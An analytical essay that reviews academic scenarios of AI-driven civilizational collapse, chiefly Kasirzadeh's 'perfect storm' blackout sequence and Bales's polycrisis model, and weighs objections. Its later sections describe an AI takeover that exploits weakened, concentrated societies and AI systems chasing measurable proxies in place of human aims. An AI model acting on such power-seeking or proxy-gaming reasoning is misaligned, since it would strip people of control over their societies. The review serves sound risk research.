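# Scenarios in Which Interacting AI Harms Compound into Civilizational Collapse

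## What these scenarios are and what they are for

The perfect storm scenario is a fictional account of how artificial intelligence could end civilization even if no single AI system were powerful enough to do it. In it, years of AI-driven manipulation, cyber insecurity, mass surveillance, distrust, economic upheaval and lost rights leave the world's societies weak and divided. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots and wars follow, and civilization may never recover.

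The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh devised the scenario in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) and named it "perfect storm MISTER" after the initials of the harms in it. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the philosopher Adam Bales, makes a related case from different evidence. Both philosophers ask whether harms usually treated as matters of ethics or social policy, such as deepfakes and job losses, could worsen one another until together they threaten humanity's whole future. Many people in the field keep these harms separate from existential risk. Kasirzadeh's example is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in a 2023 interview that his worries about human survival were different from the ethical concerns of the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, which he did not think "existentially serious".

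### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh wrote the scenario as a counterpart to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003. In it, a superintelligent AI, meaning one that far outdoes people at achieving goals, tries to make as many paper clips as possible. It kills people because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. Kasirzadeh considers this story typical of the *decisive hypothesis*, the view that existential risk from AI consists of abrupt, large-scale events, typically caused by a superintelligent system, that kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Her own *accumulative hypothesis* is that smaller AI harms can build up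 over a long period and weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

The labels can mislead a little, because the accumulative story also includes a sudden event, the blackout. The stories differ in how much of the damage the event does by its own force. The paperclip maximizer would destroy a healthy society as easily as a weakened one, whereas the cyberattack is fatal only because so much had already gone wrong. Kasirzadeh adds that in the accumulative scenario the trouble starts from many AI systems rather than one, and spreads through particular clusters of institutions rather than reaching everything. She compares the build-up to greenhouse gas emissions, which are trivial individually but not in total. She regards the two hypotheses as complementary, so someone can accept hers and still worry about superintelligence.

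Other writers have since taken up the distinction. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, use it to sort the risks that arise when AI becomes part of larger social systems. The philosopher Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, draws on it to argue that debates about whether humanity will survive AI have considered too few ways in which it might not. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the term differently, applying "accumulative AI risk" to harm that develops through a user's repeated exchanges with an AI system, for example through a long run of chatbot replies that are each harmless alone. This concern is about users, and it can be well founded even if Kasirzadeh's claim about civilization is wrong.

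### What counts as the end

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. This is Ord's definition, which Kasirzadeh and Bales also use. A permanent worldwide dictatorship would qualify, even if nobody died in setting it up. A high death toll alone is not enough. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe and the 1918 influenza killed between 50 and 100 million people, but Grey and Segerie class both as catastrophic rather than existential because humanity recovered.

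*Civilizational collapse* is the breakdown of the institutions and infrastructure that support large societies. The most workable test comes from *Climate change and the threat to civilization* (Steel, DesRoches and Mintz-Woo, 2022), which says that a civilization collapses when it can no longer maintain its essential functions of government, above all security, the rule of law and the supply of basics such as food and water. The paper describes three grades of collapse. In a local collapse, particular places fail while the rest of the world largely copes; the paper's example is the Syrian civil war. In a "broken world", cities and some whole countries have failed across the globe, and the surviving states are in poor shape. In a global collapse, people have abandoned nearly every large city, no working nation state remains, and world population has fallen significantly.

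The test is what a society can do for its members. Researchers have often defined collapse instead as simplification, in which hierarchies flatten or systems of government break up. *What is societal collapse?*, an article from the University of British Columbia, points out that this definition would count the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century as a collapse, though most people would celebrate it.

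A collapse is an existential catastrophe only if civilization never recovers. A scenario that ends with dark cities and spreading wars has not yet reached an existential catastrophe and may be far from one. Grey and Segerie, citing a 2020 analysis, note an argument that collapse without later rebuilding is possible but extremely unlikely. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which the accumulated harms produce a catastrophe that is not existential.

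### How harms compound

A *polycrisis* is a set of crises whose interaction does more damage than they would do separately. The French thinkers Edgar Morin and Anne Brigitte Kern coined the word in the 1990s, and it came into wide use after 2022. For example, the Covid-19 pandemic had already strained public finances and supply chains when Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised grain and fuel prices, and governments deep in debt from the pandemic had less money to offset the increases. Kasirzadeh calls her own scenario a "perfect storm", a phrase that, as she explains, spread from a book and film about a shipwreck and describes several manageable things that happen to coincide. "Polycrisis" fits her scenario better in one respect, because the harms in it cause and aggravate one another rather than merely coinciding.

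Much of the compounding is supposed to happen through *feedback loops*, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Petr Jedlička, 2026) uses the textbook example of a bank run. Customers believe that their bank is about to fail, so they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals make it fail even if its finances were sound. Feedback loops can also counteract a change. When predators multiply, they run short of prey, and their numbers fall again.

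Bales remarks that a reinforcing loop is most worrying when its effect fades slowly, or not at all, from one round to the next. Suppose a shock does one unit of harm and each round adds half as much as the round before. The total never passes two units. If each round adds nine-tenths as much as the last, the total approaches ten. If each round adds as much as the last or more, the total grows without limit until something outside the loop stops it. Showing that a loop exists is therefore not enough to judge how serious it is. Whether it makes a bad year somewhat worse or brings down a government depends on its strength and the strength of any loops that counteract it.

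*Response capacity* is a society's ability to notice a problem, agree that it exists, and act together against it. A town that has spent its emergency budget on a flood has less response capacity when a fire breaks out a month later. A town whose residents cannot agree on whether there was a flood also has less. Bales treats response capacity as central because a harm that reduces it makes every other harm harder to deal with, including harms not directly connected to it.

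The last term is *risk factor*, which EA Forum's *Existential risk factor*, an encyclopedia entry that takes the idea from Ord, applies to anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe. The term is more useful if it covers only things that make a catastrophe from another source more likely but couldn't cause it alone. The usual example is war between great powers, which the forum writer poppinfresh (2022) examines in *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive but speed up the development of the weapons that later kill it. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI-driven distrust would leave the world less able to survive an engineered pandemic, but deny that distrust, job losses and surveillance could end civilization by themselves.

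### What a scenario can establish

An *illustrative scenario* is an invented but detailed course of events meant to show how an outcome could happen, not to forecast it. The paperclip maximizer and the perfect storm are examples. Steel and colleagues say their collapse scenarios are "not predictions"; they want to know whether any plausible mechanism leads to collapse, and what might counteract it. A *threat model*, in Bales's usage, is a systematic assessment of such mechanisms and need not tell a story.

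Bales compares the exercise with NASA's planning for a space mission. NASA looks for failures plausible enough to deserve study or a precaution, without trying to prove that any of them will happen. By this standard, a scenario succeeds if its route to disaster is conceivable, contains no plainly impossible step, and leads to an outcome bad enough to justify checking. Meeting this standard is a modest but real achievement. Before Kasirzadeh wrote her scenario, skeptics could fairly ask how surveillance and financial instability were supposed to bear on human survival. Her scenario proposes a connection in steps that people can test.

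The scenarios are harder to check than an engineer's list of possible failures. Engineers can follow up their list with hardware tests and records of earlier flights, but nothing similar exists for the collapse of a worldwide civilization. Steel and colleagues observe that the collapses known to historians and archaeologists were all local, so any account of how local failures grow into a global one is bound to be somewhat speculative.

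A scenario cannot show that its route is likely. Each added step makes the story less probable, even as the detail makes it more convincing. If a story needs six steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 26 per cent chance. But a hypothesis can come true by many routes, so ruling out one story does not refute it. If no attacker could black out three continents, some other shock might still cause a weakened world to collapse. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be so, but it only compares the two hypotheses, and both could be very improbable.

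Bales's method also rules out a forecast because the model is conditional. It assumes, without argument, that power stays spread among many governments and companies, that change stays slow enough for people to keep up, and that no AI agent pursues its goal without limit, as the paperclip maximizer does. Within those assumptions, Bales considers only how things might go wrong, and mentions but does not discuss the possibility that AI will help those who defend computer networks more than those who attack them. This is a sensible way to look for possible failures, but estimating how probable they are also requires considering what might go right.

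### Three questions and three answers

Bales divides the polycrisis model into three claims, and they make good questions to put to any scenario of this kind.

One question is whether each harm can happen, for example whether AI really does help people carry out cyberattacks or spread disinformation, and on what scale. Much of the evidence people cite for these scenarios addresses only this question. The length of the list of harms proves little, since anyone can lengthen it by dividing its items more finely. Bales illustrates this by noting that one could count disinformation spread on Monday and on Tuesday as separate harms, though nobody would learn anything from doing so.

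To say that AI harms worsen one another is to claim that together they do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. If cyberattacks would do ten units of damage without AI disinformation, and disinformation would do ten without the cyberattacks, the two together must do far more than twenty. Two harms that merely occur in the same year do not meet this standard. Interaction can also reduce the damage. Bales concedes that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation, which would limit other harms.

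One test is whether the combined harms end civilization or destroy humanity's potential in some other way. Harms can multiply one another and still add up to no more than a depression or a lost decade. A scenario can also pass this test for reasons unrelated to compounding. If an engineered disease were deadly enough to kill nearly everyone, the outcome would be existential even without other harms. Bales notices this and concentrates on cases in which the interactions make the catastrophe much worse or much more likely.

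Writers on these questions hold three main positions. Kasirzadeh argues that compounding harms can end in collapse, with grids, markets and governments failing together and unable to recover. For Bales, the main danger is that a few people, companies or states could hold nearly all the power, or that AI systems could make the decisions that shape society and people could no longer regain control of them. Grids could keep working in such a world, and its governments might be stronger than any today. The third position is that compounding stops short of either outcome because people notice what is happening to them and resist. Jedlička supplies much of the argument for it, objecting that Kasirzadeh's scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse and shows a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He still thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict,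 some of it set off merely by expectations of what AI is about to become.

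## The perfect storm scenario: six harms and a worldwide blackout

The most detailed case that compounding harms could end civilization is the perfect storm scenario, which Kasirzadeh published in February 2024 and revised in January 2025. The revised version opens in 2040, when AI has spread through homes, factories and cities, along with the internet of things, everyday objects that collect data and exchange it online. Nothing has collapsed yet, but six kinds of harm have been building up for years. The scenario depends on how much they have weakened the world before anyone attacks a power grid.

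### The background harms

In the 2024 text, AI-generated material has polluted the information that people rely on. Hardly anyone can tell a deepfake from a real recording, and propagandists use AI to tailor messages to individuals. They sway elections, drown out opponents and provoke unrest by exploiting existing divisions. Bales points out that disinformation can do harm both by making people believe false things and by making them distrust reliable information. The distrust matters more in the perfect storm, because people who have learned to doubt every broadcast will also doubt a true one telling them where to find water during a blackout.

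Digital security has also decayed. Criminals break into household devices, such as smart mirrors and refrigerators, and steal identities on a large scale. Attackers also link hijacked devices into *botnets*, networks that one person or program controls. A botnet can flood a target with so much traffic that it stops working. In the scenario, AI-powered botnets attack power grids and communication networks, and each attack is slightly more sophisticated than the last. Meanwhile, private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop more infectious and deadly pathogens. Kasirzadeh cites research by Collaborations Pharmaceuticals on this point, but it concerned compounds similar to the nerve agent VX, so it is evidence about poisons more than about diseases.

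Both democracies and autocracies use AI to watch their citizens, often in the name of national security. Kasirzadeh treats China's social credit system and the US National Security Agency's mass data collection as early examples of a practice that is now worldwide. People who know that a system is constantly evaluating them grow careful about what they say. Fewer dissenting opinions circulate, and trust in the media, government and private institutions falls sharply in several countries.

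The economy in 2040 is in worse shape than ever before. Companies have been installing AI since the late 2020s, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The change came too fast for most workers to retrain. Few of the expected new jobs appeared, because AI systems also took over their own maintenance and improvement. Countries have also split into rival economic blocs.

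The sixth harm, the infringement of rights, overlaps with surveillance. Breaches of privacy have become routine, and people censor themselves because they feel watched everywhere. Kasirzadeh considers this especially insidious because no official has to forbid anything. When a government bans a newspaper, its opponents can protest the ban, but they can't point to articles that people were too afraid to write.

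These harms interact before the crisis starts, mostly by eroding trust. Deepfakes make people doubt what they see, surveillance makes them wary of the state, and in the 2024 version deceptive investments make them wary of banks. A society could perhaps cope with any one of these, but all of them together leave few institutions that most people would believe in an emergency.

### The crisis sequence

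Kasirzadeh tells the crisis as a continuous story, which divides into seven steps:

1. An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Essential services fail, and billions of people are left in the dark.
2. Economies and financial markets crash.
3. Protests and riots break out as people lose money and services.
4. The distrust that built up before the blackout deepens social divisions and blocks efforts to restore order.
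5. Governments are so occupied with crises at home, and with broken infrastructure, that they cannot coordinate a global response.
6. Regional conflicts become larger wars. Countries or armed groups attack out of desperation or because they see an opportunity, possibly using AI weapons without legal limits.
7. So many essential systems have failed together that the collapse cannot be reversed.

Kasirzadeh's wording of the final step is more cautious than this list's. She writes that recovery would be extremely challenging and that "the potential for irreversible collapse is a stark reality", but she leaves open whether anyone eventually rebuilds.

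In a side branch that runs alongside the main sequence, AI systems have been making small errors for years without doing much damage. During the crisis these errors grow, because markets are volatile, regulations are in upheaval and engineers keep adjusting the software. The failures then spread to healthcare and communications. For example, a program that orders a hospital's medicines based on past demand might work well in an ordinary year but badly in the week after a blackout, when many more people are injured and half the suppliers have stopped responding. The side branch adds to the disorder of steps 3 and 4 and makes it harder for governments to talk to one another in step 5.

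Most of the background harms contribute to particular steps in the sequence. The decay of digital security leads to the cyberattack in step 1. Economic weakness makes the crash in step 2 worse, and mass unemployment would give many people a reason to join the riots in step 3. Manipulation and surveillance have produced the distrust in step 4. The rival blocs of the 2025 version would make cooperation in step 5 less likely and might supply the opposing sides for the wars in step 6. The infringement of rights is the most weakly connected, since it acts mainly through the distrust in step 4. The AI-made pathogens play no part in the seven steps.

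The background harms therefore worsen the initial damage and prevent people from repairing it. In a society with plenty of capacity to respond, engineers would restore the grid, the police would keep order in the meantime, and unaffected countries would send help. A blackout across three continents would still be a terrible disaster, but a temporary one. Steps 4 and 5 are meant to explain why the blackout in this scenario doesn't end.

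### Two versions of the economy

The February 2024 version is set in 2035, and its economy has different problems. Financial firms use AI to create complex investments that look safe but are not, and buyers struggle to tell them from ordinary ones. These products do the most damage in countries with already fragile economies. Trading programs also react to market signals so quickly that they can set off *flash crashes*, which are sudden, steep price drops. This version does not include mass unemployment or rival blocs.

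In the 2025 version, Kasirzadeh rewrote this economic background but left the crisis sequence almost word for word the same. A sympathetic reader could see this as a strength. If the sequence needs only an economy that is fragile for whatever reason, then more than one history could lead to the same outcome, as the accumulative hypothesis would suggest.

The two economies would probably fail in different ways. The 2024 text describes the markets as "already destabilized by AI-induced manipulations" when the power goes out. That leads fairly directly to step 2, in which frightened investors try to sell, discover that many of their holdings are worthless, and the panic spreads. Unemployment works more slowly, through lower spending, lower tax revenue and public anger, so it explains riots better than it explains a sudden market crash. Since the sequence hardly changed when its economic cause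 did, it cannot depend closely on how that cause works. Testing the link between AI and the crash would mean examining two separate mechanisms.

### The argument from systems

The scenario illustrates a more general argument, which Kasirzadeh takes from systems thinking as set out by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. Kasirzadeh treats the world as a network of connected subsystems, including the economy, politics and the military. In such a network, a small change in one part can have a disproportionately large effect, a disturbance can spread from part to part, and feedback loops can form. A superintelligent AI could destroy civilization by exploiting all these properties at once, turning every important subsystem to its own goal too fast for anyone to interfere. Kasirzadeh argues that lesser AI systems could cause a collapse through a different process, which has four elements.

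The disturbances start in many AI systems, so there is no single machine to switch off. Their wider effects may take a long time to appear. They spread only to subsystems that rely on AI for critical functions. They amplify one another, as when unemployment makes people more receptive to propaganda and the resulting unrest leads a government to expand surveillance.

The remaining element is a loss of self-correction. Societies normally contain problems because regulators intervene, journalists expose abuses and voters remove bad governments. If the accumulated harms weaken these checks, an escalating process may reach a point where they can no longer contain it. Kasirzadeh notes in a footnote that researchers do not yet know which early warnings would show that a society was approaching that point. The footnote is relevant to Jedlička's objection that Kasirzadeh's scenario contains only feedback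 that makes things worse. Her theory also includes feedback that limits harm, but the scenario never shows a regulator, court or protest movement trying to stop the process and failing.

A small mathematical model helps explain the loss of self-correction. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models adaptive capacity, which grows through exploration and shrinks when AI assistance replaces it. If AI use stays below a critical intensity, the capacity can settle at a high level or at zero, with a threshold between the two. For example, if the high level is 0.8 and the threshold is 0.3, a shock that removes 0.4 leaves the capacity at 0.4, which is above the threshold, so it climbs back to 0.8.

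More AI assistance slows the capacity's growth at every level. This lowers the high level to, say, 0.7 and raises the threshold to 0.4. The same shock now leaves the capacity at 0.3, below the threshold, so it declines to zero. If AI use passes the critical intensity, the high level disappears and the capacity declines even without a shock.

Kasirzadeh makes a very similar claim about the blackout, that a blow a healthy society would survive can destroy a weakened one. The model may also explain why people might not see the danger, since a system's current performance is a poor guide to how well it will cope when conditions change. But the model covers one capacity under one pressure, while the perfect storm involves six interacting harms, and we can't assume that a whole society has a threshold of this kind.

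### Resilience lost unnoticed

Vredenburgh gives financial crises as a real example of this pattern. They happen when many connected banks become vulnerable over time and some event then exposes them all, not when a single powerful bank manipulates the world economy. Over decades of deregulation, banks came to hold less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties stayed small and regulators saw no reason to tighten the rules. This borrowing kept the system stable but also hid how fragile it was becoming. Eventually, reserves throughout the system fell so low that it could no longer absorb a shock it would once have survived.

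The example suggests that an early accident may not serve as a useful warning. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, philosophers who study how humanity might survive AI, think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to win support for a ban on dangerous AI systems. Vredenburgh agrees where the risk is decisive, but doubts that an accident would have this effect for some accumulative risks. While a system is still robust, it absorbs accidents and few people are alarmed. By the time an accident is frightening enough to change policy, the system may already have passed its tipping point.

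The *precautionary principle*, which roughly forbids choices that carry a sufficient chance of very serious harm, runs into a similar problem. Installing one more AI system in an office adds almost nothing to the danger and may bring real benefits, so the principle permits it. It would permit each later system for the same reason, although it might well forbid the whole series if someone considered all the choices together. Vredenburgh sees no neutral way to decide whether a government should judge the choices together or one at a time, and expects politicians to judge them one at a time.

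Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a description of politics, but they think the principle itself, properly applied, would require a ban at some point. Each year of AI development makes the technology harder to remove from society, and the risk of continuing for another year should include that effect. They admit that it might be hard to tell in practice when a ban had become necessary. This is a large concession for the perfect storm scenario, which is dangerous because nobody knows how much resilience is left.

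The financial analogy supports the early part of the scenario well. Connected institutions can grow fragile for years without anyone correcting the problem, and a shock can then do far more damage than it would have earlier. The analogy gives much less support to step 7, permanent collapse. Economies have recovered from financial crises in part because governments and central banks could rescue the banks from outside. Nobody outside a worldwide civilization could rescue it, so its collapse might be harder to reverse than any banking crisis, but we can't tell from the history of banking whether it would be permanent.

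### Two objections

Kasirzadeh answers two objections to her hypothesis. One is that civilizations have collapsed before, and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that no earlier civilization was as closely connected as the present one. Covid-19 began in one region and soon disrupted economies, supply chains and daily life worldwide. The failure of a major sector or region could spread the same way.

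This answers half of the objection, by giving a good reason to think that a modern breakdown would spread further than past ones. It also suggests why recovery might be harder, since survivors of a local collapse could trade with places that were still functioning, or move to them, and a worldwide collapse would leave fewer such places. But a collapse can be worldwide without being permanent. The pandemic reached almost every country without bringing civilization down, and the connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines and medical knowledge. The other half of the objection remains, because Kasirzadeh doesn't try to explain why the survivors could not rebuild even over several centuries.

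The other objection is that nobody could track or predict the combined effect of so many small disruptions, so the hypothesis would be of little use for assessing or reducing risk. Kasirzadeh replies that its complexity is an advantage. She argues that the paperclip maximizer is simple and elegant but leaves out how AI interacts with society, and that studying those interactions can reveal where a society is vulnerable and help make it more resilient. This is a persuasive reason to study the subject, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a realistic model can still be too complicated to use.

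Kasirzadeh leaves most of the tools needed to make the scenario usable to future research. She calls for ways to recognise when disruptions are becoming critical, formal methods for mapping how one harm leads to another, and new techniques for calculating the combined risk. She also wants computer simulations based on system dynamics, a method that traces how quantities such as unemployment and public trust affect one another over time. Her practical proposals in 2024 were less demanding and included a regularly updated checklist of how AI projects contribute to wider risks, and a network of local and regional oversight bodies similar to environmental protection agencies.

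Financial regulation suggests a better reply than the one she gives. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have extensively used *stress tests*, which estimate whether a bank would still have enough capital and cash after a sudden shock. Regulators can then find out which banks would fail in a bad crisis without having to predict the next one. Vredenburgh recommends developing comparable ways to measure how vulnerable social systems are to AI. If researchers managed this, the complexity of the perfect storm would matter much less, because a government could look for weaknesses without working out the whole sequence in advance.

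The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes efforts to build resilience against AI harms as uneven and largely untested. Its examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, preparing responses to AI-assisted cyberattacks and teaching people to judge what they see in the media. Each addresses a particular harm, so a government could make progress on all of them without learning how it would cope with several harms at once.

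*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) emphasises that resilience is always resilience to something, which is partly why it is difficult to measure. To arrive at measurable indicators, the paper concentrates on the risks from AI agents, systems that can act on a user's behalf. A bank's stress test is similarly specific, with a defined shock and a defined standard for passing. The accumulative hypothesis concerns a society so weakened that many different shocks could bring it down, and it is far from clear what a single test for that would measure. Narrower tests, such as one of how a country would handle a long blackout during a disinformation campaign, seem more achievable.

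Mapping the causes has also proved easier for a single chain of events than for a whole web. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts a definition much like Kasirzadeh's, but its flowchart follows only one development, in which AI displaces human labour and people lose their autonomy in an economy that AI dominates. The flowchart includes no blackout or war. The paper also identifies a practical obstacle to prevention that applies equally to the perfect storm. The original hazard is capable AI, which people want for its benefits, so they are unlikely to stop the process at its source. Prevention would mostly have to come later, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's economic and social needs are still met.

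## The polycrisis view: interacting harms end in concentrated power or lost control

Bales starts from many of the same harms as Kasirzadeh, but his scenarios usually end with a few people, or AI systems themselves, taking control of a world that keeps running instead of collapsing. This is catastrophic because nobody else can change how that world runs.

### A starting point without superintelligence

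Bales's assumption that power stays spread among many governments and companies requires little, since it excludes only an actor that could safely defy the united opposition of the rest of the world. Bales counts even the years after the Cold War as meeting it, because other countries could still check the United States, although it was far ahead of everyone else.

He assumes that people can keep up with change, but they may still suffer from adapting too slowly, and they may need AI tools and quicker institutions to follow events. AI agents become common and may be resourceful. A military drone might pursue its target independently, and an AI chief executive might try one strategy after another to raise the share price. But unlike the paperclip maximizer, neither would conquer the world to achieve its goal.

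In this scenario, AI improves rapidly, matches or surpasses people at a growing number of tasks, and becomes central to the economy, the military and scientific research. The assumptions exclude the usual suspected causes of disaster as starting points, so any disaster that follows must have begun with more ordinary harms.

The model's starting assumptions don't constrain the outcome. Bales explicitly drops them when discussing possible outcomes, and extreme concentration of power breaks the assumption of many rival powers. This is consistent, because a world with many powers can become a world with few, but anyone using the model then has to explain what happened to the checks that existed at the start.

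### Seven harms

The first of the model's three claims, HARMS, is that AI will do damage in several distinct ways. People may misuse it for cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation and weapons. AI systems may cause accidents. The spread of AI through the economy may also lower wages or destroy jobs, and concentrate wealth and power, without anyone intending it. The claim requires only that enough of these harms occur, not all of them.

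Bales illustrates the harm from cyberattacks with WannaCry, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. That loss is serious but tiny compared with the end of civilization, so the argument depends mostly on the other two claims. Accidents could do more damage. An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than the people it replaces might still do more harm if many hospitals depend on it and all fail when it does.

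The concentration of wealth and power gets much more attention here than in the perfect storm. Automation may reduce the value of low-paid work while making highly paid workers more productive. It may also shift income from workers to the owners of capital, who are already richer than most. Inequality between countries could grow too, because a handful of them, mainly the United States and China, develop most of the advanced models.

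### How one harm makes the others worse

Bales defends INTERACTION, the claim that the harms compound, with an argument about response capacity. This is simpler than examining all 21 pairs of the seven harms to show how each pair might interact. Hackers might steal the knowledge needed to build AI-designed weapons, for example, and people embittered by inequality might be readier to believe propaganda. Bales instead describes four ways in which AI harms could reduce response capacity.

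If AI increases unemployment and inequality, it could break the social contract. Bales draws on Peter Turchin, and on Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, whose accounts of inequality and unrest differ in many details. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, both to avoid falling behind and to gain some of its power, but there are too few places for them. Those who miss out may try to overthrow the elite, and they can find supporters among others who feel cheated. The conflict can last for years or lead to a coup attempt, and a government fighting for survival has little attention for other problems.

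Institutions can also run out of people, money and time. At the worst points of the Covid-19 pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. Small groups armed with AI-assisted cyberattacks or biological weapons could put governments under similar strain, and repeated disasters can make people defeatist. The lasting damage depends partly on how often the shocks come. If a health system needs a year to recover from an emergency, one every ten years does little lasting harm, but one every six months wears it down. The pandemic showed that a single shock can exhaust institutions, but it isn't evidence that AI will cause shocks often enough to keep them exhausted.

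Wealthy people may barely notice the trouble. The closure of a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, and a gated community keeps out some of the violence. The people most able to act would then have little reason to do so. Bales cites Jared Diamond's argument that insulated elites contributed to past collapses. The argument seems most convincing for slow harms, since a long blackout would affect gated communities too. It is also somewhat at odds with the struggle for elite status, because rulers who fear a coup have good reason to watch for trouble.

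Finally, disinformation may spread just as AI is changing society too fast for most people to stay well informed. For instance, a parliament that cannot agree on whether AI caused a wave of layoffs is unlikely to pass a sensible law about them.

Inequality is behind both the broken social contract and the inaction of elites. If governments spread the gains from AI widely, both mechanisms would be much weaker, though exhausted institutions and bad information could still do harm.

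### Three endings

CATASTROPHE is the claim that the combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe. Bales admits that any argument for it is speculative and offers three routes.

In the first outcome, power becomes extremely concentrated. People, companies and countries with the best access to AI grow richer and more influential, which gives them even better access. Surveillance and autonomous armies let autocrats control more than any ruler before them. Governments might normally break up monopolies, but by this point disinformation and division have made it hard for anyone to organise resistance. The world could end up with totalitarian states, companies that wield vast political power, or a few countries that dominate all the others.

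Past examples suggest that great suffering would follow. Bales argues that even a milder version could be an existential catastrophe if it shut humanity out of a much better future. The blog post *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) similarly rejects a future under AI or a small unelected group, "even if we are materially well off". But the regime would have to last to count as an existential catastrophe, and a dictatorship that fell after eighty years would not qualify, however horrific it was. Bales gives little reason to expect permanence except that rulers will probably use their power to keep it, so evidence that surveillance stabilizes regimes would help his case.

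The next ending, systemic control loss, can happen without a dictator. As AI does more and more work better, faster or more cheaply than people, groups that delegate to it outcompete groups that refuse. Eventually AI systems make the main decisions shaping society. Even if they are very good at their jobs, they may produce a bad world, because many would serve one company or country at the expense of others. Their competition could enrich a few people or waste everyone's resources on wars.

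Other systems would pursue a measurable target instead of what people really want. Bales gives the example of the h-index, which scores researchers partly by how often others cite them. A researcher could raise it by publishing papers with errors that provoke replies. People already chase such targets, but more capable systems could do so on a larger scale. Reversing course would be hard because people would have lost skills, AI would make decisions too quickly for them to follow, and any group that stepped back alone would fall behind.

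The last ending is an AI takeover. Bales argues that a society in polycrisis would be an easier target than one like today's, which he acknowledges there are reasons to think could resist. He doesn't offer a new argument that AI systems will seek power. In a polycrisis, powerful people might already have handed much of their control to their AI systems, and a divided public would be slow to recognise the danger. Concentrated power is also easier to seize, because one strike can capture more of it. Bales mentions a proposed historical parallel: the Spanish conquered large parts of South America, where power was concentrated, more easily than North America, where it was dispersed. An AI system would therefore need less ability to take over a society in polycrisis, and a weaker drive for power might be enough to make it try, because the attempt would be less risky.

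The polycrisis is only a risk factor in the takeover case. Bales also concedes that systemic control loss could happen without a polycrisis, although concentrated power and weakened societies would make it more likely. Evidence that people are handing decisions to AI therefore does little to confirm that cyberattacks, disinformation and job losses make one another worse.

### Weak societies and strong rulers

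The perfect storm would be existential only if people never rebuilt, while Bales's first two endings would be existential only if people never regained control. A safeguard against one kind of disaster might make the other more likely. For example, emergency powers and constant network monitoring could help a government keep the electricity on, but they would also be useful to a government that never intended to give them up.

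The model seems to require governments to be both weak and strong, because the four mechanisms describe societies that cannot cope, while a lasting dictatorship needs a state that copes very well. Bales suggests in a footnote that AI might lower state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its policies) in some countries or respects and raise it in others. It might also weaken a state first, allowing an authoritarian coup, and then help the new rulers build a much stronger one.

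Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, see the same two dangers. They borrow Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which free societies survive because state and society balance each other's power. Artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI at least as capable as people at all decision-making tasks, could upset the balance in either direction. A state might use it to watch and control everyone, becoming a "despotic Leviathan". Or private groups might gain so much from it that the state loses its authority and becomes an "absent Leviathan".

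Part of the tension disappears once we separate what a state can do from what a society can do. A government may be excellent at finding dissidents and poor at running hospitals, and its citizens may be unable to organise against it. But a state that AI has made more capable could also stop some cyberattacks or contain an epidemic, making those harms smaller than the model predicts. The version in which a weak state becomes a strong one avoids this difficulty, but it also requires the coup to succeed and its leaders to rebuild a government that the crises have damaged.

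Order and breakdown could also coexist. Carvalho (2025) explores the unlikely but severe possibility that human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy while breaking down democratic institutions and the social fabric and causing human productivity to collapse. Carvalho sees the closest precedent in the cultural devastation that colonialism brought to indigenous societies. The colonial powers survived the collapse of those societies, and the owners of AI could likewise continue to live in an orderly world while most other people face ruin.

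### Losing influence without a crisis

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control even while the economy booms. They reason that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems depend on people. Wages equal about 60 per cent of US output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so businesses have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even destructive ideologies have needed living followers to spread them. If AI takes over these roles, each system can continue without people, and there is less pressure on it to serve them.

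Kulveit and colleagues cite rentier states as evidence that a government's dependence on its citizens matters. These states live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues also explain why an obvious remedy for job losses might fail. If AI takes most jobs and the government supports everyone by taxing AI companies, people keep their incomes but lose political influence, because they now depend on the government's payments and it no longer depends on their taxes.

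Gradual disempowerment could be mild or severe. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to obtain necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Bales cites this work in support of systemic control loss, but gradual disempowerment could happen without exhausted hospitals or a wave of disinformation. It is therefore an alternative to the polycrisis model as well as support for it.

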